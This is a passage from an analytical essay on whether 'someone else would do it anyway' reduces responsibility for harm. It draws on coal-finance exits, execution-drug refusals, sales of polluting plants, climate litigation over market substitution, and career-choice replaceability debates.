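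The data don't always show how much each bank contributed to a shared loan, so some existing lenders may have taken on a larger share. The data also miss some private loans. But long-term debt on the companies' balance sheets fell too, which is hard to explain if the companies had merely borrowed from lenders outside the database. For the more exposed companies, R for finance was probably well below 1.

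Less money for coal companies doesn't necessarily mean less coal burned. Green and Vallee found that, after 2015, a coal power station whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed to strict banks was 41% more likely to close in a given year. They found no such pattern before 2015. In the countries where Green and Vallee had data, emissions also fell at exposed power stations that stayed open.

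The January 2024 draft estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of emissions from coal power, without subtracting the emissions from whatever replaced the lost electricity. Coal power emits nearly twice as much as the average source, so Green and Vallee suggested halving the estimate to be cautious. Even if other power stations replace all the electricity, so that R for electricity is 1, closing a coal plant still halves the harm when k is 0.5. The abstract of the published *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* puts the reduction in emissions from energy production at 0.62 gigatons.

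Comparing more and less exposed companies can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose one coal plant closes and another, whose owner's banks restrict coal lending less, stays open longer to supply the closed plant's customers. The second plant is in the comparison group, so its longer life widens the gap between the groups and makes the policies look more effective than they are. World coal production was still growing when Green and Vallee wrote, so this kind of replacement is a real possibility.

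These results also don't show what would happen if only one bank left. The banks with coal policies had previously provided 60% of the industry's debt financing, so few large lenders remained to take their place. When the US Department of Justice pressured a smaller set of banks in Operation Choke Point, the affected borrowers replaced all the financing they had lost with loans from new lenders, according to a study that Green and Vallee cite.

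*Can Banks Save Mountains?* describes a different kind of failure. Some banks had promised to limit loans to companies that mine coal by removing mountaintops, but the policies didn't meaningfully change average lending or the amount of this mining. Larger banks and those under media pressure were more likely to cut such loans. On average, though, the banks hadn't really left, so this isn't a case of other lenders fully replacing them.

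### Drugs for executions

Most executions in the United States are by lethal injection, and until 2010 nearly all began with the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Hospira, its only American manufacturer, gave up making it in January 2011. The company had planned to produce the drug in Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none of it would be used in executions. States turned to another sedative, pentobarbital, but that July its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, told distributors not to supply prisons. The European Union restricted exports of both drugs in December. By the time Pfizer imposed its own controls in 2016, more than 20 other drug companies had already done so.

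The effect varied by state. In 2013, Texas turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and face lighter federal oversight than large manufacturers. It executed 13 people in 2011, 16 in 2013 and 13 in 2015, so the manufacturers' refusal made little visible difference. South Carolina couldn't find a supplier and executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024. It resumed executions after passing a law that let it keep its suppliers' names secret. R was close to 1 in Texas and close to 0 in South Carolina for those 13 years.

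Other states changed the drug or the method. Florida, Ohio, Oklahoma and Arizona began using midazolam, a sedative that many anaesthetists consider too weak to keep a person unconscious through the rest of the procedure. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025.

The Death Penalty Information Center, a research group critical of how states carry out executions, counted 46 executions in 2010, 20 in 2016 and 11 in 2021. It is unclear how much of this decline the manufacturers' refusals caused. The annual total had already halved by 2010 from 98 in 1999, when the drugs were easy to get. Juries were also passing fewer death sentences, and the pandemic delayed executions in 2020 and 2021. By 2025 the total was back to about its 2010 level. Every state lost the same manufacturers, so we can't compare them with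 a group of unaffected states. South Carolina's experience is better evidence than the national total that the refusals prevented or delayed some executions, but it doesn't show how many.

It is also hard to show that executions went wrong more often. The political scientist Austin Sarat classified about 7% of lethal injections up to 2010 as botched. The Death Penalty Information Center described seven of the 20 attempts in 2022 as visibly problematic, but it used a different definition, and 2022 was an unusually bad year. Many of the problems that year came from staff struggling to insert a needle, which the old drugs would not have prevented.

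Two executions in 2014 probably went wrong for different reasons. Clayton Lockett died 43 minutes after his execution began in Oklahoma, which was using midazolam for the first time. State investigators mainly blamed a badly placed intravenous line. In Arizona, Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die after staff gave him 15 doses of midazolam and a painkiller. The drugs are a more likely explanation in his case.

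I think k was probably above 1 where states switched to midazolam, if we count the prisoner's suffering as well as the death. The case is much weaker for compounded pentobarbital. Replacement drugs caused no suffering in states that couldn't carry out executions at all. But where a manufacturer's refusal prevented no deaths, any extra suffering had no benefit to offset it. The same refusal could therefore have helped prisoners in South Carolina and hurt some elsewhere.

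### Polluting plants with new owners

When a company sells a factory, production usually continues, so the main question is whether the new owner runs it less carefully. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied 888 sales involving 1,105 polluting plants in the United States between 2000 and 2020. They compared changes in toxic releases at sold and unsold plants for each chemical, allowing for differences between industries, states and years.

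The plants did not pollute measurably more or less under their new owners. Duchin and colleagues also found no significant change in recycling, waste treatment or efforts to stop pollution at its source. The sellers' and buyers' other plants didn't become cleaner either, so the sales don't seem to have freed up money or attention to reduce pollution elsewhere. In an earlier abstract, Duchin and colleagues reported that pollution per employee rose after a sale, but in the published abstract they report only that pollution levels did not decline.

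This contradicts the assumption that a replacement will be worse, in a setting where we might expect it to hold. The buyers were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be private companies and 5.1 points less likely to have a rating for their environmental and social conduct. They faced less public pressure, yet the plants were about as dirty as before, so k was close to 1 on average.

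The result doesn't rule out changes at individual plants. Duchin and colleagues calculate that their tests could detect a change of about 2 to 3% of a standard deviation. A change that size can be large for a typical plant, because a few plants release far more than the rest. The average release of a chemical from a plant was 16,893 pounds a year, while the median was 483. The standard deviation must be at least the difference between the two, about 16,400 pounds, and 2% of that is about two-thirds of the median release. The tests are therefore better evidence about the biggest polluters, which account for most of the harm, than about a typical plant.

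The sellers may not have been careful owners. They were more likely to sell plants that polluted heavily, and to sell after an environmental scandal. Many of the buyers were their suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners. A company that sold an unusually clean plant to an unrelated buyer might see a different result.

Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, compared public and private companies using American data from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies emitted about a third of a standard deviation less greenhouse gas than comparable public ones and were less likely to incur environmental penalties, even though private companies disclose less and attract less attention. The emissions result held when Shive and Forster matched each private company with a similar public one. Companies owned by private-equity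 investors, who buy businesses to resell them at a profit, did no better or worse than public companies.

In a study of how companies respond to having to disclose their pollution, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel also found that plants owned by public companies performed worse than privately owned ones. So a public company can't assume that a private buyer or competitor would do more harm.

But neither comparison shows that moving a plant from a public to a private company would make it cleaner. Companies that choose to stay private may differ from public ones in other ways, and Shive and Forster could only partly adjust for this. Private companies made up just 7.4% of their full sample, which favoured large companies, and many of the private energy companies were cooperatives owned by their customers. Such cooperatives may behave quite differently from a private company that buys an unwanted chemical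 plant.

### When can a careful company stay careful?

A company can be more careful than its competitors only if it has some discretion over how it does the work. Chen and Wittry (2026) point out in *Production and Externalities* that regulators cannot easily observe many production decisions, which gives companies a lot of discretion. Their example is a drug company that markets opioids aggressively, at a cost to society far greater than any legal penalty. A more cautious company could sell the same drug less aggressively. But if the equipment and the rules determine almost everything, a new owner will change little. This may partly explain why the plants that Duchin and colleagues studied stayed as dirty as before.

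Discretion also lets a company become careless without anyone noticing. It is easier for a company to stay careful when customers, investors or regulators can tell whether it is being careful and respond. Among public companies, Shive and Forster found lower emissions where mutual funds owned more of the shares and where boards were larger. They thought closer oversight might explain this, though the companies may have differed in other ways.

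Outsiders can also reward companies for selling a harmful business when the sale doesn't reduce the harm. After companies sold polluting plants, their environmental ratings rose by 27% of a standard deviation and regulators took action against them less often, even though the plants polluted just as much under their new owners. A company that kept such a plant and paid to run it more cleanly might have got less credit than one that sold it. A sale works better if the buyer agrees to keep the seller's restrictions. When Lundbeck sold its pentobarbital business to Akorn in late 2011, Akorn agreed to keep the drug away from prisons.

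A company must also be able to afford to be careful. Shive and Forster cite evidence that cutting greenhouse gases costs power companies money, and they found that public companies whose share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news had higher emissions. If buyers won't pay extra for cleaner production, a company with thin margins may have to match its careless rivals or lose business to them. If it matches them, it can no longer claim that it does less harm than they would.

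CVS's earnings rose despite the lost tobacco sales because its prescription-drug benefits business made up for them, according to AJMC's *CVS Taking Tobacco From Stores Prompted Quit Attempts, Sales of Cigarettes Dropped*. A company doesn't have to be as large as CVS to withdraw, though. For *People over Profits*, McDaniel and Malone (2014) interviewed representatives of six grocery stores in New York and Ohio that had voluntarily given up tobacco, and some of the owners had done so for health or ethical reasons. A grocer that stops selling tobacco can still sell food, but a shop that makes most of its money from cigarettes would have to find another business.

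## How have courts tested the claim?

A company that wants to open a coal mine or an oil field usually needs government permission, and the government must often consider the effect on the climate first. Burning coal releases far more carbon dioxide than mining it, so the developer has a strong interest in showing that blocking the mine wouldn't reduce the amount burned. It argues that customers would buy the same amount from another mine. Lawyers call this market substitution, or perfect substitution if the replacement share, R, is 1. Australian critics call it the "drug dealer's defence", because a dealer can also say that his customers would buy from somebody else.

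The nickname is a criticism of the moral premise, since most people would condemn the dealer even if his customers would have bought from someone else. Judges have spent more time on the factual premises. Officials need evidence for their decisions, so a court can ask why they believed that R was 1.

### Missing figures

In 2010 the US Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases out coal on federal land, studied four proposed leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The leases would extend the life of two mines that provided almost 20% of the country's coal, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Tenth Circuit Holds Bureau of Land Management Improperly Relied On Unsupported and Irrational Assumption*. The BLM concluded that national carbon dioxide emissions would be about the same without the leases, because the same amount of coal would come from elsewhere. Two environmental groups,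 WildEarth Guardians and the Sierra Club, sued, arguing that replacing so much coal from other mines would be very difficult, as ELR's *Wildearth Guardians v. BLM* reports.

The groups won their appeal in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), decided by the United States Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit. Judge Mary Beck Briscoe wrote that the BLM had not referred to the country's stores of coal or to how fast mines could extract them, according to The Rural Blog (2017). The BLM also had not analysed the price difference between Powder River coal and other coal. Powder River coal is generally cheaper, so power stations that lost it would have had to pay more, and some would have burned less coal. The BLM had in effect assumed that higher prices would not reduce demand. The judges said its approach "contradicted basic economic principles", as E&E News'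 *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* reports. They required the BLM to revise its analysis but did not rule that a better analysis would have to end in a refusal.

A case like this would probably be harder to win today. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Court told judges to give federal agencies substantial deference over the scope and detail of environmental reviews. It also held that the agency approving the railway didn't have to assess the oil drilling and refining that might follow, because those were separate projects. An agency that leases coal might now argue that it can ignore emissions from power stations for the same reason, without claiming that they would happen anyway. If it did make that claim, judges would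 have to accept weaker support for it. But the Court didn't endorse perfect substitution, and agencies must still give reasonable explanations. The BLM's assumption was weak enough that it might fail even under this more lenient approach.

An Australian judge had more freedom than judges in most climate cases to decide whether he believed the argument. Gloucester Resources appealed after the New South Wales planning commission refused it permission to mine 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years at Rocky Hill. In most climate cases, the court decides only whether officials acted lawfully. This court had to decide for itself whether the mine should go ahead, as Walker (2019) explains in *What will and won't change as a result of this decision*.

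In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*, Preston (2019) refused consent for a coal mine. The company had not persuaded him that other mines would supply the coal. AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019) attributes this to his review of the latest expert evidence, including on the demand for coal. He also gave a reason that depended less on market forecasts, which was that a mine's unacceptable harm doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical other mine might do the same. This comes close to rejecting the moral premise, but he was describing an uncertain replacement, so it is less clear what he would have said about a certain one.

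The judge refused the Rocky Hill mine mainly on social and economic grounds, according to Clayton Utz's *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions*, and might well have refused it without the climate reasoning. That reasoning has still influenced later decisions. In September 2019 the New South Wales planning commission relied on similar reasoning when it rejected the large Bylong coal mine, according to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*.

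### A coal mine in Cumbria

The fullest test of the argument in these cases came from north-west England, where the British government approved an underground coal mine in December 2022. The mine would produce over 60 million tonnes of coal by 2049 to make coke for steelmakers' blast furnaces. Holgate (2024), in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others*, sets out the case that West Cumbria Mining, the developer, made at a public inquiry.

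Coal from the Cumbrian mine would cost about $70 a tonne to produce, compared with $75 to $165 at American mines, which supplied most coal of this type to Britain and Europe. Many of the American mines were "swing suppliers" that start and stop production as demand changes. The company said that these mines would cut their output by as much, or nearly as much, as the Cumbrian mine produced, although nothing would prevent them from selling to other buyers.

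Michael Grubb, a professor who gave evidence for a local campaign group, showed that substitution had to be almost complete to keep the added emissions small. He estimated that burning the Cumbrian coal would release the equivalent of 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If 99% of it replaced American coal, the remaining 1% would add 2.2 million tonnes, more than the 1.85 million tonnes the company expected from operating the mine after measures to reduce its emissions. If only 90% replaced American coal, the remainder would add 22 million tonnes.

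The company objected that Grubb had ignored how much cleaner its mine would be than the American ones. Its consultants later calculated that total emissions wouldn't rise as long as at least 92% of the coal replaced American coal. A mine adds nothing to emissions only if R × k reaches 1, so their figure implies that American coal caused about 9% more emissions per tonne (k is about 1.09). This calculation does not appear to have reached the inquiry or the minister. Even if it was right, Holgate pointed out, the mine would add nothing to emissions only if about 55 million tonnes of American coal stayed in the ground until 2049 simply because Cumbrian coal was cheaper for European steelmakers.

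The American mines' obvious alternative was to sell to Asia. A 2020 report for the company claimed that no such market existed. But by September 2021 the company was relying on a different consultancy, Wood Mackenzie, which reported that China was importing more of this type of American coal and that sales to the rest of Asia were likely to grow. The company also said that it could export its own coal to Asia if European demand disappeared. It never explained why Asian steelmakers would buy Cumbrian coal but not the American coal it had displaced, and it did not estimate how much they might buy.

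Asian demand doesn't by itself prove that the world would burn more coal, because a Chinese steelmaker might buy American coal instead of Australian coal. But to show that the mine would add nothing to the total, the company needed to trace these sales to a mine that would produce less coal as a result, and it traced them only as far as the American mines.

The planning inspector who ran the inquiry accepted that the mine was too small to affect the world price of coal. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because even a tiny change in price applies to the whole market, and the extra purchases can still equal a large share of the mine's output. The company's better argument was that the price of coal has little effect on how much steel people buy. If that is true everywhere, demand for coking coal is nearly inelastic and R is close to 1.

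The inspector found only that "a significant degree of substitution" was likely, yet concluded that the Whitehaven mine would have a broadly neutral effect on emissions. The minister went further and said it would have no material effect "regardless of whether there is perfect substitution or not". On Grubb's figures, even 90% substitution would leave 22 million tonnes of extra emissions. The High Court overturned the approval in September 2024 and found the minister's approach to substitution inconsistent and irrational, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission*.

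By then the government had stopped defending the approval, leaving only the company to do so. In June 2024, in a case about an oil well in Surrey, the UK Supreme Court had ruled that an environmental assessment must include the emissions from burning the oil. The government accepted that the company should likewise have assessed the emissions from burning its coal. Holgate ruled that the minister couldn't treat a significant degree of replacement as full replacement. He stressed that he was judging the legality of the decision and not its merits, so he did not determine what R would have been.

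### Adani and Shell

Uncertainty about substitution helped the developer in the litigation over the Carmichael mine, which the Indian company Adani planned in Queensland. In 2015 the state's Land Court, which makes recommendations on mining applications, accepted that power stations would get their coal elsewhere if the mine didn't go ahead, and recommended approval. The federal environment minister was more cautious, saying that the mine's effect on global emissions depended on several unknowns, including whether its coal would replace coal from other suppliers. The Australian Conservation Foundation challenged his approval in the Federal Court and lost in 2016, then lost on appeal in 2017. The Foundation had to show that the minister had acted unlawfully, so he didn't need to prove that other suppliers would provide the same amount of coal if the mine didn't go ahead.

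The argument also helped Shell overturn a court order. In 2021 the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie won a ruling that Shell must cut its emissions to 45% below 2019 levels by 2030. The order included emissions from customers burning the fuel Shell sold. Shell appealed, partly by arguing that others would sell the fuel instead.

In *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024), the Hague Court of Appeal agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, even where no statute required it. The court also rejected Shell's claim that it had no influence over what its customers burned. But it cancelled the lower court's order to cut emissions, mainly because climate science didn't supply a percentage that a court could impose on a single company. It added that the order might achieve nothing.

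About a third of the customer emissions that Shell reported came from oil and gas it had produced, and the rest came from fuel it bought from other producers and resold. The 2021 order let Shell choose how to comply, so it could have complied by reselling less. The producers would then have sold the same fuel through another trader, and customers would still have burned it. Under Dutch law, a claimant needs a sufficient interest in a claim. To test this, the judges compared what would happen with and without the order, and they weren't satisfied that emissions would differ.

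Shell based part of its evidence on Enron's bankruptcy in 2001. Its expert, the economist Richard Druce, found that the bankruptcy affected the market for immediate delivery of oil for only a few months before other traders took over.

Milieudefensie replied that Shell would be much harder to replace, because its trading arm had tankers and storage terminals and financed independent producers. The group calculated that Shell earned about $86 on each barrel of oil and gas it traded, compared with Enron's $1. The judges answered that the $86 also had to cover the cost of finding and producing oil. Besides, Shell could sell less fuel while its trading arm kept offering ships and storage to whoever took over the sales.

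Milieudefensie's experts, Erickson and Green, cited estimates that if the United States stopped issuing licences to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 times the lost American output, which puts R between 0.4 and 0.8. The judges accepted that limiting production might reduce emissions, but said that limits on one company's sales were different because other companies could more easily replace those sales. They also said the experts hadn't explained how such limits would raise prices for consumers. Milieudefensie also argued that the order would discourage other companies from investing in fossil fuels, but the judges dismissed this as too speculative.

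The judgment is therefore weak evidence that competitors would replace the output of Shell's own wells. The judges said that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty, though they didn't have to decide. In April 2026, Milieudefensie began a second case, asking for an order that Shell stop developing new fields, which Shell couldn't obey by reselling less.

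The first case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026 and had not ruled by 13 October, according to Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026). In a statement in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*, Milieudefensie said it expected the court's advisers to give their opinion at the end of 2026 and the judges to rule in early 2027. It also accused Shell of claiming both that a forced cut would endanger energy supplies and that other companies would supply the oil and gas instead. If that account is fair, the two claims are consistent only if other companies would replace Shell's supply slowly or incompletely, in which case the order would reduce emissions for at least a while.

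### Who has to prove it?

When the evidence about substitution is poor, the outcome can depend on which side has to provide it. In Cumbria, the developer offered no estimate of Asian demand for the displaced coal and lost its approval. In The Hague, the campaigners couldn't explain how the order would affect prices, and they lost.

It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on a developer that wants permission, because it knows its market and can afford to model how prices would change. A campaign group that wants a court to restrict a company, however, is a claimant and normally has to prove its case. But the burden of proof may not have decided the Shell appeal. Another trader could have taken over the resale of existing oil without drilling anything, so Shell might have won on this point even if it had carried the burden.

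Whether someone else would do it anyway doesn't matter if a court thinks the duty holds whatever other people do. The Hague Court of Appeal decided that Shell had a duty without first asking whether Shell's compliance would lower world emissions. It considered what would otherwise happen only when deciding whether to order a particular cut. On its reasoning, a company can have a duty to reduce its emissions even if a court would refuse to order a cut because the order would make no difference.

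A French court may have given the effectiveness argument less weight. In June 2026 it ordered the oil company TotalEnergies to account for its customers' emissions (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026). Milieudefensie says the court rejected TotalEnergies' argument, which Shell had also made, that such an obligation would be ineffective, but Milieudefensie has an interest in reading the ruling that way. The French ruling also doesn't necessarily contradict the Dutch one, because an order to account for emissions is different from an order to cut them by a fixed percentage.

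Governments have tried a related argument. In January 2026 the Hague District Court ruled that the Dutch state had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands, from climate change. The judges said that a state can't use other countries' inaction to justify doing too little itself, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Dutch Court Draws On ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026). They ordered the government to write emissions targets into law, and in April it announced it would appeal. Their reasoning mostly answers the claim that one country's contribution is too small to matter. A court could accept that reasoning and still ask whether a coal company's rivals would dig more if that company dug less.

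## Does one employee's refusal change anything?

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work as a charity doctor in the developing world. If she takes the job, she saves ten lives a week. If she turns it down, the charity hires the next-best candidate, who saves nine. On this calculation, Sophie's taking the job saves one additional life a week, although she treats all ten patients herself.

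Likewise, an oil company engineer whose work does 10 units of harm a year adds only one unit if her replacement would have done nine. If her replacement would have done 11, taking the job prevents one unit. MacAskill thinks an altruistic engineer might well cause less pollution than her replacement, and he argues that no victim would then be worse off because she took the job.

The share of a worker's good that would happen without her is usually a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. When MacAskill estimated the value of a whole career, he assumed that half of the good a charity worker does would happen anyway. He also guessed that a typical graduate with a lucrative job could fund two workers at charities ten times as effective as the one she would have joined. On these assumptions, funding them would do 40 times as much good as joining the charity herself. The figure rises to 200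 times if nine-tenths of her charity work would have happened anyway, and falls to 20 times if none of it would have.

### Where the replacement comes from

Sophie's replacement probably had another job, which someone else may then have to fill, so one refusal can start a chain of replacements. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple calculation for ignoring this chain. Todd's more sophisticated analysis considers the impact of every step.

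Suppose Anna turns down a marketing job at a large cigarette company. Ben takes it and is more enthusiastic about it than she would have been. He leaves a rival company, which hires Carla to replace him. Carla leaves a smaller company, which can't find a replacement at a wage it can afford and cuts the position.

| Job | Yearly harm if Anna accepts | Yearly harm if Anna refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | 10 (Anna) | 12 (Ben) |
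| Rival company | 8 (Ben) | 7 (Carla) |
| Smaller company | 5 (Carla) | 0 (nobody) |
| Total | 23 | 19 |

Anna's refusal prevents four units of harm over the whole chain, although it adds two in the simple calculation, which compares her only with Ben. She could not have known this, because the vacancy that nobody filled was two companies away.

The effect of Anna's refusal depends heavily on how the chain ends. If someone who had been out of work took Carla's old job and did the same five units of harm, the total after Anna's refusal would be 24, one more than if Anna had accepted. If Carla had left a hospital instead, patients might have lost a good nurse. Anna also starts another chain with whatever job she takes instead.

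80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* mentioned both chains in 2012 but considered their effects small in investment banking because the jobs are competitive. That competition is a good reason to expect a bank to fill the first vacancy quickly, but it is weaker evidence about the last vacancy.

### Fewer applicants

Nobody can trace the chain behind a real job in this much detail, but economists can try to estimate how many jobs disappear, on average, when one person stays out of an industry.

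A worker sells labour, so the formula for a seller who leaves a market applies here, with wages in place of prices. If the supply of labour to the industry has an elasticity of 3 and employers' demand has an elasticity of 1, R is 0.75, and each refusal removes a quarter of a job on average.

If 1,000 refusals would reduce the number of posts in an industry by 250, then each refusal removes a quarter of a post on average. Few employers would change their wages because one applicant withdrew, and most refusals change nothing, but occasionally one leads an employer to cancel a vacancy. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) makes this argument about people who join an industry, and gives tentative estimates of how many jobs each of them adds. The same estimates indicate roughly how many posts an industry loses when one person stays away.

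| Type of work | Possible example | Posts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of places | Medical school | About 0 |
| Skills that transfer easily | Banking, consultancy | Less than 0.5 |
| Workers strongly prefer this field | Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 |
| Very specialised | GiveWell, which evaluates charities | Close to 1 |

These estimates come mostly from theory, and the few measurements vary too widely to improve them much. For the elasticity of nurse supply to an individual hospital, 80,000 Hours cites Sullivan's estimate of 1.3 to 3.8 and a later estimate of 0.1 by Staiger and colleagues. If the hospital's demand had an elasticity of 1, R would be between 0.57 and 0.79 using Sullivan's estimate, and 0.09 using the later one.

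Counting filled posts can also understate replacement, because an employer with a vacancy may ask the remaining staff to work longer hours. It may also accept a weaker candidate without raising the wage. Whether that reduces the harm depends on what the skill is for. A tobacco company sells fewer cigarettes with a weaker copywriter, but a weaker safety engineer at a chemical plant might miss a leak.

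### Extra pay for work that people object to

If many people refuse a kind of work on moral grounds, employers should have to pay more for it. *Joining the Dark Side*, a student thesis by Tait (2022), reports that Frank's *What price the moral high ground?* (1996) documented such a pay premium.

More recently, *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) combined surveys, administrative data and laboratory experiments. In the administrative data, which came from Switzerland according to Tait, work that people regard as immoral paid higher wages. This could have other causes, since a tobacco company might pay well because it is very profitable. The experiments address that problem, at least in the laboratory, and immoral work led to higher wages in them too.

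A wage premium shows that many people's reluctance costs employers money, but not that one more refusal would. If everybody disliked a job equally, an employer could replace anyone who left at the same higher wage. A single refusal can push the wage up only if people differ in how much they mind the job, so that each further recruit costs a little more than the last. Schneider and colleagues found that people do differ. Those who were more willing to act immorally took immoral work more often in the laboratory, and they were less averse to jobs in firms and industries that others considered immoral.

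MacAskill also expects controversial careers to pay more because fewer people want them, yet he describes the same careers as competitive, with more applicants than jobs. Both can be true if the extra pay attracts enough applicants. While qualified applicants outnumber jobs at the going wage, one refusal reduces the number of applicants but leaves the number of jobs unchanged. His account therefore fits the claim that a refusal changes nothing, provided that the surplus applicants exist and can do the work.

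If the people who mind least end up in harmful jobs, whoever replaces a scrupulous employee will probably have fewer scruples. This sorting gives some support to the lesser-harm version of the argument, but it makes a difference only in jobs where employees can use their own judgement.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that people avoid such work mainly because they don't want to be involved, rather than because they are concerned about the consequences. People with this motive would presumably still refuse if they heard that someone else would take the job. Their refusals can still raise the wage, so employers may find it harder to replace people partly because many workers ignore the replaceability argument.

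### Who is hard to replace?

The most obvious reason one employee's refusal might change something is that their skills are rare. In 2015, 80,000 Hours pointed out that an employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, and that the best candidate is often much better than the next. How much better depends on the field. The best candidate's refusal changes little if the runner-up would do 98% as much, but it matters a lot if the runner-up would do only half as much. The subtitle of a post 80,000 Hours published in August 2019 makes the same point about large hiring rounds: the answer "flips depending on the distribution of applicant ability".

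Senior employees are often harder to replace because their successors need years of training. A student who gives up a place at a British medical school frees it for someone else, so the number of doctors stays the same. But 80,000 Hours thought it reasonable to estimate that each qualified doctor adds 0.6 of a doctor's job, so one who leaves the profession would reduce the total.

Some employees' refusals matter because of the decisions their jobs let them make. A large company will always find another finance chief, as Andrew Fastow said of Enron, so R for the post is 1. But the replacement may decide differently about which losses to disclose, and a sudden resignation may make the auditors examine the accounts more closely. In a job like this, the relative harm, k, matters more than whether someone fills the vacancy.

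A refusal can also have more effect if others see it and follow. Suppose R is 0.8, so that one refusal removes a fifth of a post on average. If a respected engineer publicly explains why she is leaving and four colleagues go with her, the five departures remove about one post. Most employees have no such following, and an employer can often persuade those who leave to do so quietly.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first and believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, and he left the project on grounds of conscience. Most of his colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory stayed. The project tested a bomb the following July, and the United States dropped two on Japan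 in August.

Rotblat was a capable nuclear physicist, but Los Alamos had many of them. He didn't run the laboratory and had no say over how the government would use the bomb. His colleagues didn't learn why he was leaving, because he had agreed not to discuss his reasons, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Nobody can observe when the project would have finished if he had stayed, but his departure probably had almost no effect on the date.

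Rotblat's work after leaving Los Alamos had more influence. He studied the medical uses of radiation and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Comparing Rotblat with whoever took over his work at Los Alamos would miss all of this. Only some of it counts as an effect of leaving, though, because several scientists who stayed until the end of the war also campaigned for control of nuclear weapons. Leaving probably gave Rotblat more authority as a campaigner.

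He had also checked whether his reason for taking part was still true. That reason depended on what someone else would do, and he stopped when he found out that Germany wasn't going to do it.

### Second thoughts at 80,000 Hours

In a 2012 post, 80,000 Hours used replaceability to defend a career in investment banking for someone who meant to give away half their pay. If that person didn't take the job, an ordinary banker would, and would probably care less about ethics. The replacement would also give far less to charity, since the top fifth of spenders donated on average about 0.4% of what they spent. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the banker would still do some harm, and that taking the job made sense only if they could do something good with it.

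By 2015, the organisation 80,000 Hours thought that people often misused the argument. Some ignored the harm they would do in a damaging job because somebody else would have done it. Others made the same mistake about good work and concluded that they would have little impact at an effective charity. 80,000 Hours explained that replaceability makes a person's true impact smaller than it looks, but doesn't establish how much smaller. Someone who causes a great harm still does a lot of damage even if half of it would have happened anyway.

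80,000 Hours admitted that it had contributed to the confusion by sometimes suggesting that a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and by using this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It apologised, partly because it feared that it had discouraged people from joining valuable organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. It still defended comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. It also kept a weaker version of its case for earning money to give away, arguing that few people donate 30% of their income, so nobody else was likely to make the same gift.

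80,000 Hours later became much more cautious. Its article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in June 2017, recommends against careers that directly cause significant harm, even for someone who expects to do more good overall. The work may violate people's rights, and people tend to overestimate the benefits, especially when they stand to gain money or status. A similar job that does no harm is often available. The article also advises against relying entirely on consequentialism, which fewer than a quarter of the 931 philosophers in one survey favoured.

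The later article adds several hidden harms that remain even if someone else would have taken the job. Harmful work may damage a person's reputation, character or motivation. It may also make such jobs more acceptable to others. The 2012 post dismissed that concern, saying that a person would have to be "a particularly messianic figure" for their choice of job to have that effect. According to the later article, the effect is probably largest for people with a public platform who do something unusual.

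The article lists marketing cigarettes, factory farming and developing weapons among the jobs that are probably too harmful, though it warns that any entry could be wrong. It leaves jobs at leading AI companies to a separate analysis. It allows exceptions, such as Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis but kept them inefficient on purpose and used the profits to save 1,200 Jewish workers. As a rough guide, the article suggests that benefits about 100 times larger than the harm might justify a job that would otherwise be wrong, though the figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 depending on a person's moral views. A ratio of 2 to 5 might be enough if the harm is only a side effect.

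The article views banking more favourably than weapons work, but no longer because someone else would do the job. It considers a person who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 of it to a malaria charity, and estimates that the gift does over 50 times as much good as an average finance job does harm. It still advises readers to check whether the work involves deceiving or exploiting anyone. One of its estimates of the harm doesn't fully subtract what a replacement would have done, although this was the central argument in 2012.

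## Can it be wrong to do harm that would have happened anyway?

Suppose a chemist knows that if she turns down a job developing chemical weapons, someone equally able will start the same week and do the same work. The replacement share, R, and the relative harm, k, are then both 1, and all the factual premises of the no-difference version are true. The only premise left to dispute is the moral one, that an act is not wrong if it leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been.

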